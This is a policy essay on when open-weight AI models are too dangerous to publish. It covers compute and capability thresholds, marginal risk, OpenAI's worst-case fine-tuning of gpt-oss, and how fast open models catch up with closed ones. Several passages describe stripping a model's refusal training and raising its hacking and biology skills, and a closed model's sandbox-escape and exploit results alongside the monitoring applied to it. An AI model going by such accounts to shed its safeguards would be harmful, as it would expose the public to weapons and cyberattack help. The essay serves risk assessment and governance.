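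The exemption makes more sense if the control was meant to prevent theft and quiet transfers, leaving developers to decide whether to publish, than if it was meant to keep strong models from foreign armies. The Biden administration had concluded in an earlier report that the government should not restrict open weights for the time being, because it could not tell whether their marginal risks outweighed their benefits. The exemption did create a loophole, since a company could escape the control by publishing its model's weights, but few companies with a valuable closed model would have been tempted to do so.

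Nobody found out how well the rule worked, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule and told officials not to enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says that the requirements would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries that the rule had placed in a second tier. BIS also promised a replacement rule. The exemption for open models seems to have survived the change of government, since the voluntary framework under which the White House reviews new models in 2026 also leaves out open-weight ones, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*.

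## How developers and governments justify a release threshold

American policymakers have mostly exempted all open models from their rules instead of deciding which are too dangerous to publish. A developer or government that wants to allow some releases and stop others needs a release threshold. It can base the threshold on the computing power used in training, the model's age, size or capabilities, or how much harm publication would add.

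### Compute, size and capability

Computing power is the easiest of these to measure. Before a training run starts, the developer knows roughly how many arithmetic operations it will take, and officials can later check the figure against the chips used. The January 2025 export rule set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning a danger to society at large.

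But developers keep getting more ability out of each operation. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second but usually does less than half that in practice, so the run probably took a few times 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model of 2024, so a threshold of 10²⁵ would cover that model but not gpt-oss-120b, which is clearly stronger.

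A model's size is a poor basis for deciding whether to release it. A size limit low enough to block GPT-3 could still allow gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's open models, which has less than an eighth as many parameters. But gpt-oss-20b solved 92 percent of the problems in a hard 2025 mathematics contest for high-school students, while GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong. Age is a poor basis too, since a model that could help a novice make a virus last year can still do so this year.

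A capability threshold comes closer to what people fear. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It sets two levels in each, High and Critical. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It is High in cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it creates new kinds of danger, for example by helping an expert develop a deadly new pathogen.

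OpenAI bases these levels only on outcomes that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ordinary scams and propaganda therefore don't count, however common they become.

The fixed 2021 comparison can also put a model over the High threshold when keeping it closed would protect almost nobody. This would happen if, for example, three open models already gave a novice as much help with a biological weapon as the new model would.

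### What marginal risk measures

Marginal risk corrects for this by comparing two futures:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it withholds them

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. Everything else people can use, including other models, stays the same whether the model is openly released or withheld.

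Two publications from 2024 made this the usual way to discuss open models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, defined marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technology such as web search allow. They proposed six steps for estimating it:

1. Name the threat and the people who might carry it out.
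2. Describe how much of this harm would happen without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Gather evidence of what open models add.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six was enough to show that open models had made things worse, but they did not call the studies wrong.

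They also assessed two harms themselves. They found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because anyone can adapt an open image generator to a particular victim and run it on a phone. They found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and nobody had shown that criminals were successfully using open models to do it. But Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools, and that stronger models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Claude Mythos Preview has put the second assumption in serious doubt.

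The other publication was the Biden administration's report on open weights, by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. NTIA (2024) advised monitoring open models instead of restricting them. It counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded each of the risks from similar closed models, from other technology and small AI models, and from weights already public. NTIA admitted that officials could hardly measure this in advance, because researchers mostly study models that developers have already released.

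If OpenAI published GPT-3 tomorrow, the marginal risk would be close to zero. Suppose that AI-written scams cost people a billion dollars a year. Publishing GPT-3 would raise that cost only if somebody could use it to run a scam that they could not run with the models already on Hugging Face. One of those models, gpt-oss-20b, is far more capable than GPT-3 and needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 350 for GPT-3, so a scammer has no reason to switch. The expected harm is about a billion dollars a year either way.

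Somebody could improve GPT-3 with further training, but they would do better to start from a newer model. The main remaining risk is that GPT-3's weights may contain personal information memorised in training, which someone could extract. OpenAI could test for this before publishing the weights.

The calculation would have come out differently in June 2020, because nobody could download anything as good. Marginal risk therefore depends on the release date as well as the model. A developer also needs to know more than the marginal risk to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their method does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of publishing, and that it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

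### How small increases add up

A more serious weakness is that every release raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose developers agree that a new open model may exceed the best existing one by up to 10 percent on some test of dangerous ability. If the best open model today scores 100, the next release may score 110, and the four after that 121, 133, 146 and 161:

1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61

All five developers have followed the rule, yet the last model scores 61 percent above the first baseline. After eight such releases, the score would be more than double that baseline. Moonshot, Z.ai and Meta each published a large model between July and October 2026, so eight releases could happen in about a year.

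The ratchet problem may be worse than it appears from the scores, because harm does not have to rise in proportion to them. If an attack has ten difficult stages and the best open model can help with nine, a slightly better model may be all a novice needs to carry it out.

Each of the five developers has calculated correctly. Once the fourth model is out, withholding the fifth prevents only the increase from 146 to 161. But nobody has decided whether 161 is acceptable. NTIA recognised this danger in 2024, when it wrote that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another equally unsafe one.

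A fixed upper limit would stop the ratchet. A limit of 150 would allow the first four releases but block the fifth, however small its step. The limit would work only if every capable developer respected it, since a limit that OpenAI sets for itself would not bind Moonshot.

### OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss

OpenAI used both a fixed limit and a comparison with other open models to decide whether to publish gpt-oss in August 2025. Other developers had estimated the dangers of their open models by measuring how often the models refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the released version, which an attacker can retrain.

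OpenAI researchers therefore acted as attackers, using the company's own training methods on gpt-oss-120b. They imagined a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing power to train an existing model further, but could not build one as good from scratch.

The researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, and found that this need not reduce its other abilities. They also trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, giving it a web browser and specialist data to practise with. They trained another to be as good as possible at hacking, using 264 competition exercises in which players break into deliberately flawed software. They did not try to improve the model's ability to do AI research, because it was far below High in that area and they thought a little extra training was unlikely to change this.

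In biology the training helped a good deal, partly because the model stopped refusing. The model became very good at written questions but was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, by one point on one test and scored below it on the others. It was generally the best of the open models, but at least one of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 came close on most tests. In further tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

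The training hardly improved the model's hacking. It still performed worse than o3, and neither model could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Most of its failures had little to do with security. For instance, it managed its time badly or gave up on promising approaches. An attacker could partly make up for this by trying repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve three quarters of the professional-level exercises. A rich attacker could afford that when searching for flaws in a private copy of some software, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

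OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either area. The company concluded that publishing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, although Wallace and colleagues accepted that it might add a little. OpenAI published both gpt-oss models on 5 August.

The tests could have erred in either direction. The researchers did not retrain the competing open models, so they underestimated those models and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But they had limited training data and used fairly simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. OpenAI was also judging its own product. It asked outside experts to review the method and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they marked as most urgent.

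OpenAI initially compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. During testing, other developers released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which were good enough at biology to strengthen the case that gpt-oss added little to what was already available. Its marginal risk had therefore fallen, although its capabilities had not changed.

Wallace and colleagues urged developers to consider absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds, because a series of releases could bring open models to High or Critical even if each one added little. Both tests supported releasing gpt-oss, and the decision looks right on the evidence OpenAI had.

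### Astra and the Critical threshold

A year later, an OpenAI model failed the fixed test by a wide margin. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a closed model it was preparing to release. It confirmed the finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra found two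 more flaws, both previously unknown, and used them in an attack. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer, and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its safeguards. It then released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). In tests with prompts designed to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also filtered requests, set stricter limits for risky accounts, and monitored the model's reasoning and actions so that it could stop a task. At first, only selected testers could use the most advanced hacking abilities.

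These safeguards depend on OpenAI running the model, except for the refusals, which an attacker with the weights could train away. OpenAI could therefore argue that Astra was safe enough to release as a closed model, but that argument would fail if it published the weights.

A company that writes its own thresholds can also change them. OpenAI announced on 18 August, between its first warning and its final verdict on Astra, that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A rewrite can make rules stricter, and OpenAI was also responding to the attack on Hugging Face. Still, outsiders will more easily trust a threshold that the company set well before it had a model close to it.

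The 2025 version already lets OpenAI lower its safeguard requirements in an area where another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause had drawn criticism.

The critics have a point, because the clause could lead developers to weaken their safeguards in response to one another. If a rival publishes a dangerous model whose only protection is refusal training, OpenAI could drop most of its own safeguards and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk is much stricter, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

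### Tiers between open and closed

Some researchers want to replace the choice between open and closed with several levels of access. In *Beyond the Binary*, written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose letting anyone download most models. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download it, through an application process like the one for UK Biobank's medical data. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these forms of access.

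The proposal is clearer about how to release a risky model than about which models are risky. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds, and they give a good example of why shared thresholds would help. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, DeepSeek published an updated R1 that did better than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure whether a model can help make weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but there was no shared test for comparing the two models' risks.

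Limiting downloads to approved researchers can also fail in practice, because one careless or dishonest researcher is enough to make the weights public. In 2023 Meta gave the first Llama only to researchers who applied for it, and the weights soon leaked onto the internet.

In November 2026 Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which had published GLM-5.3 in August, proposed a more detailed scheme. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Under the framework, a developer may publish a green model. For a yellow model, the developer should release it in stages, limit it to approved users, or offer it through an API while deciding whether to release the weights. For a red model, the developer should suspend the release.

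To judge whether a model crosses the threshold, a developer considers what it enables people to do, who might misuse it, where they might run it, and how well society could withstand the harm. The model crosses the threshold when the combined risk from the first three factors exceeds what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should cross it at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because more people can misuse it and the developer cannot step in. This adjustment is sensible, but they leave its size to the developer's overall judgement. Including society's defences is also sensible, but it is unclear whose defences should count. A country that screens DNA orders and repairs its software quickly may cope with a model that would overwhelm its neighbour, and a developer that publishes weights cannot keep them out of the neighbouring country.

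They also match the amount of testing to the model's distance from the closed frontier. An open model that exceeds every closed one would get the most intensive tests, with outside audits, while one well below the frontier would get much lighter testing. This saves effort but has the same weakness as Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier, since an open model could be well below Astra and still be dangerous. Tse and colleagues reduce this problem by adding fixed red lines for cyberattacks, biological weapons and other dangers. They also tell developers to review regularly whether many small increases have added up to a large one.

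### Choosing which attackers to test for

The result of a safety test depends on the attacker the developer assumes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes that developers describe this attacker before testing. The description would cover six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment and infrastructure, money, and time. Medical researchers similarly commit to a plan for analysing a trial before they see the data. A developer that committed to a description in advance could not choose a conveniently weak attacker afterwards, and outsiders could compare its tests with those of other companies.

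OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns novices, but when its researchers tested gpt-oss, they imagined an expert team with millions of dollars. This mismatch makes sense for an open model, though it would be strange for a closed one, because an expert team can remove an open model's safeguards and publish the altered version, as Tse and colleagues point out. A novice then only has to download it, but would still lack the team's laboratory skills. A developer therefore needs to describe both attackers and what the experts can pass on to the novice.

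Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately well-funded state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The company expected such questions to become harder to settle. Publishing weights cannot be undone, so an inconclusive test should count more heavily against it than against selling access.

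### The EU's rules for open models

The EU's AI Act combines a compute threshold with tests of what a model can do. As adopted in 2024, it requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer can skip the first two requirements if it publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model under a free and open-source licence. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open probably does not qualify, because it requires larger businesses that sell access to sign a separate agreement.

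The EU AI Act's exemption for open models ends if a model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can argue otherwise, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The developer of such a model, open or closed, must test it, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce the risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

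Using compute to decide which models need expensive tests is better than using it to ban publication above a threshold. Compute is a rough measure of risk, but if it wrongly flags a model like Llama 3.1 405B, the developer only does some unnecessary work. Missing a model that needs testing is more worrying. If gpt-oss-120b did stay below 10²⁵ operations, the EU AI Act would have required none of OpenAI's worst-case tests unless the Commission had designated the model as posing systemic risk.

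European law also covers some dangers that OpenAI's thresholds for gpt-oss left out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with the European rules in mind, has a section on harmful manipulation, such as election interference. The Preparedness Framework does not track this as a risk of severe harm.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. According to Özcan and colleagues, it encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards and clear documentation before release, because misuse of these models is hard to monitor. Developers must still report serious incidents involving a model with systemic risk, but they will often learn of them only from hosting companies, victims or the news.

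The Act does not set a level of danger above which a developer must withhold the weights. Under the code, developers write their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk. A company that wants to publish a powerful model in Europe is therefore the first to judge whether it is too dangerous, and the Commission can prevent the release only by finding fault with that judgement before the weights are out.

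## How long a withheld capability stays scarce

A dangerous capability that a developer withholds stays scarce only until a rival publishes an equally good model. This delay, the capability lag, limits how long the adaptation buffer can last. Most estimates for 2026 fall between two and seven months, although estimates from tests with secret questions are eight to ten months.

### The lag in hacking

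*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months. AISI gave two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, 70 short hacking tasks. Eighteen of the tasks needed only a general technical background, and eight normally required ten or more years of cybersecurity experience. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier.

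AISI also tested longer attacks on simulated company networks. One network has about 20 machines, and attacking it requires 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks. A model may also get stuck because it can't follow a long plan, rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

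AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It warned that the newer, shorter lag might not last, because no open model had yet matched Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's open model equalled Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with better defences, though neither model completed AISI's hardest one. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so the lag was just under five months. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the comparison and gave both models the same tools. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and a successful attack cost about $42.

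The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a similar result for GLM-5.2 with different tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's hacking ability close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. CAISI combined the results of several tests with item response theory, a method from exam scoring that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and tested the newest closed models with their outer filters switched off, so refusals would not make them look weaker.

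A four-month lag can still mean a large difference in ability. One of CAISI's tests gives a model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine and scores how powerful an attack the model builds from each. GLM-5.2 earned 21 percent of the available points, and Mythos Preview earned 57 percent.

### The lag in general ability

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

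Epoch AI's test for "significantly better" is lenient toward open models. Epoch AI recalculated the scores on many random samples of the data and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the samples. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. CAISI also found a six-month lag in general ability for GLM-5.2, which it judged similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

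Mozilla used a different kind of data to estimate a 4.4-month gap between open and closed models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. Mozilla fitted one trend to these estimates for open models and another for closed models, then measured the time between the two trends.

The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) by Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning. For each open-weight model, he measured the time from when the first closed model with an equal or higher score on a common index went on public sale to when the open model's weights became public.

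| Open model | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

### Why the estimates differ

Two studies disagree on how long open models took to match OpenAI's o1-preview, a closed model released in September 2024. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that DeepSeek-R1 matched it on several benchmarks after 4.3 months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) used its own selection of tests, on which R1 was still clearly behind. By its measure, an open model caught up only after 8.5 months, when DeepSeek published an improved R1.

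Developers can train for a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident, because its questions are on the internet. The LessWrong analysis covers 17 benchmarks and measures the time between the first closed model to reach each score and the first open one. The lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are mostly secret. Some of the difference may come from how the models were run, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosts, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

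CAISI's results fit this pattern. On a public test of graduate-level science, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent and Mythos Preview 93. On a secret test that asks models to rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview 80. The gap was smaller on the science test partly because that test is too easy to separate the best models. But Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding as somewhere between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had built.

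The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day for every day without a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it and 93 days behind on 3 December. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in hacking than AISI did, but they measured it in October, when the best open model was from August. That model would have been four or five months behind at its release.

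All of these studies measure the lag from a closed model's release, although its developer has had the model for longer. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, it took 114 days to release Claude Fable 5. A lag of five months from release would then be almost nine months from the end of training. A later release would also shorten the measured lag, even if rivals caught up no sooner.

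A model can be close to the frontier in one area and far behind in another. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in understanding photos of furniture assembly. Kimi K3 was only three months behind on Raschka's general index, but it was well behind the top American models in hacking. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32.2 percent overall in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), against an average of 76.2 percent for those models.

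Hacking tests are more useful than general indexes for deciding whether to withhold a dangerous model, and five months is a reasonable central estimate of how long open models take to catch up. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for biological weapons. Most of these figures also measure past lags, based on the age of the newest closed model that today's best open model can match, but a developer needs to know how soon somebody will match the model it has just built, which it can learn only by waiting.

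### When would the lead disappear?

Mozilla's figures can be turned into a forecast. Suppose the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every *d* months, and open models are *L* months behind. Closed models have doubled their task length *L/d* times since they were where open models are now, so their lead is:

2^(L/d) = 2^(4.4/5.5) = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

If the best closed model can manage a 12-hour task, the best open one can manage about seven hours.

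Mozilla also estimates that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Open models therefore gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5 ≈ 0.075 of a doubling on closed ones each month. At that rate, closed models' lead of 0.8 of a doubling would disappear in 0.8/0.075 ≈ 11 months, or around August 2027.

One of several weaknesses in this forecast is that the measurements are too rough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 an upper bound 2.3 times its best estimate, so the uncertainty about one model is larger than the lead of 1.74. Only 31 of METR's tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of them.

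Small changes in the doubling times also change the answer a lot. If the doubling time for open models is 4.5 months instead of 3.9, the lead lasts about 20 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the same data, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. If closed models improve that fast and the doubling time for open models is 3.9 months, the lead grows.

The forecast also assumes that open developers would keep improving just as fast after catching up. They are now partly following a path that others have found, which they could no longer do once they caught up. If both trends continued, open models would be 1.74 times ahead of closed ones by the summer of 2028, which few people expect.

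A similar forecast has already failed. In June 2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended a trend in the Artificial Analysis index and projected, partly as a joke, that the lag would reach zero around 3 December. On that day, Raschka found a lag of 93 days using a different Artificial Analysis index.

The studies disagree on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that it shrank after 2025, while Epoch AI found that it grew slightly. The LessWrong analysis found that it was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, and had grown since. Cloutier and colleagues think the lag moves in cycles. A leading lab jumps ahead by finding a new way to improve its models, then the others work out what it did and catch up. They found that open developers took about half as long to catch up in each cycle as in the one before, but there have been only three cycles.

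### How other developers catch up

Once a lab shows that a method works, others no longer have to repeat all the failed experiments that came before it. They can read published research, hire people who know the field and study how the leader's products behave. They can also use distillation, which means training their own model on a stronger model's answers. This can take much less compute than having their model discover good answers by trial and error.

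Epoch AI's data suggests that a developer following another can nearly match its model with much less computing power. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, published in January 2026, scores 148 on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier, scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train its model and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many. It labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, but even if OpenAI used only half that amount, Moonshot used less than a fifth as much computing power as OpenAI.

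People disagree about how much of this is due to distillation. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of building "a sophisticated internal platform to conduct large scale distillation" of American models. Dean Ball doubted that distillation could explain how good Moonshot's Kimi K3 was, even though his employer, OpenAI, would benefit from a crackdown. Nathan Lambert also thinks people overstate distillation's role, because changes in training methods are making it less important.

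If rivals rely mainly on distillation, closed developers could lengthen the lag by detecting and banning the accounts used for it, or by keeping a model off the market. Neither measure would gain much time if rivals rely mainly on their own research.

Mythos Preview is a partial test of whether withholding a model keeps its abilities scarce, because Anthropic never offered it to the general public. Less than five months after Anthropic announced it, Z.ai published GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the hacking skills of GLM-5.3 to those of Mythos Preview. Keeping the most dangerous model from the public therefore did not keep its abilities scarce for long. Distillation may still have helped Z.ai, since it could have distilled other strong models that were on sale.

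Chips are a more lasting constraint. China has received only about 10 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. This is probably one reason Chinese developers are still behind. The shortage may matter more if future advances take more computing power to copy, but so far it has delayed them by months rather than years.

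### American attempts to slow the spread

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw both. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order. Some accounts date the release to 13 June, but CAISI, which downloaded and tested the weights, gives the 16th, and The Context's *GLM-5.2 Ships Its Weights* (2026) appeared that day.

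A week later, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, people in Silicon Valley were praising GLM-5.2 as an agent that matched Claude Opus 4.8, while officials were still debating how to release Anthropic's models. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese military hackers were probably "laughing hilariously" at the Americans for cutting each other off. CAISI later found GLM-5.2 well behind Opus 4.8 in both hacking and software, so the praise was exaggerated. But the order had still made the best American models unavailable just as a strong Chinese model became free.

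The order is very unlikely to have slowed Z.ai, which must have trained GLM-5.2 before the order took effect. At most, it stopped rivals from distilling Fable 5 until Anthropic restored access on 1 July. An order like this could keep a capability scarce for longer if foreign developers needed access to the American model to copy it, but if they would have matched it on the same date anyway, the order would only delay access for American customers.

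By October, a Lawfare analysis had described the government's reviews of new models as a licensing system in practice, though the White House's voluntary framework leaves out open-weight models.

The government did threaten the Chinese developers directly. On the same day in July that Kratsios accused Moonshot, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". American companies need a licence to export to a business on that list, so a listing can cut a developer off from American chips and software. Uren thought it almost certain that the government would add some Chinese technology companies to the list. As of early December, the government does not appear to have listed Moonshot. The company published Kimi K3 soon after the threat and Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

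Z.ai's history suggests that a listing would not have stopped Moonshot. The Commerce Department put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025. When Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out 17 months later, CAISI judged it to be probably the best open model in the world. By then Z.ai had also gone public in Hong Kong, and by July 2026 its market value had risen about tenfold, to $65 billion. Z.ai might have moved faster with unrestricted access to American chips, so the listing may have lengthened the lag somewhat.

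The US government also considered banning Chinese open models. According to Uren, a source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Mozilla's Raffi Krikorian wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", and there is no sign that the government has reversed that decision since.

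A ban on using Chinese models in the US would have done very little to keep dangerous abilities scarce. Criminals would have ignored it, and people in other countries could have kept downloading the models legally. It would mainly have affected American companies that had good reasons to use the models, such as Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to analyse July's attack in hours instead of days.

### What Beijing could do

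China has more influence over the lag than the US does, because its companies publish most of the best open models. In July 2026, Beijing was reportedly considering export controls on new ones. Uren found this plausible, since a government that values order would not want its companies to give powerful hacking tools to everyone. He suspected that the "golden age" of highly capable open models was ending.

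Chinese developers had not stopped releasing open models by December. Z.ai and Moonshot both published stronger models after the reports of possible new controls, so any such controls did not stop them. Chinese developers also have a commercial reason to resist controls. Zixuan Li, a director at Z.ai, said in November 2025 that the company had to be open for people to use its models, particularly overseas.

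Developers have tried a milder precaution. Moonshot said it removed hacking data before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Keeping the data might have made it even better at hacking, but a model that is good at programming and long tasks seems to need little specialised training to attack a network.

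Raschka's figures give a rough idea of what a complete Chinese ban on publishing models would achieve. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. If Chinese companies had published nothing new since the summer, the lag in general ability would have been nearly three months longer. It could have been even longer, because American developers of open models also learn from the Chinese ones. But companies elsewhere might have published more to win the users that Moonshot and Z.ai gave up.

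Three extra months would help companies repair software but would matter little for a new vaccine. A ban would also not keep the models from the Chinese state, which could still use whatever its companies built.

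## Whether an older model stays as weak as it was at release

A developer that publishes an old model because it is weak relies on tests of what the model could do when it was new. After those tests, people can train the model further, connect it to better tools, let it attempt a task many more times, and run it more cheaply. If these changes add enough ability, a model that passed a safety test can later become dangerous.

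### One base, two models

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days later. The newer model's card, *GLM-5.3*, states that Z.ai built both on the same base model, the network produced by the first and usually most expensive stage of training. Every improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 came from post-training, the training done after that stage.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
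|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: triggering known bugs | 77.2% | 84.5% |
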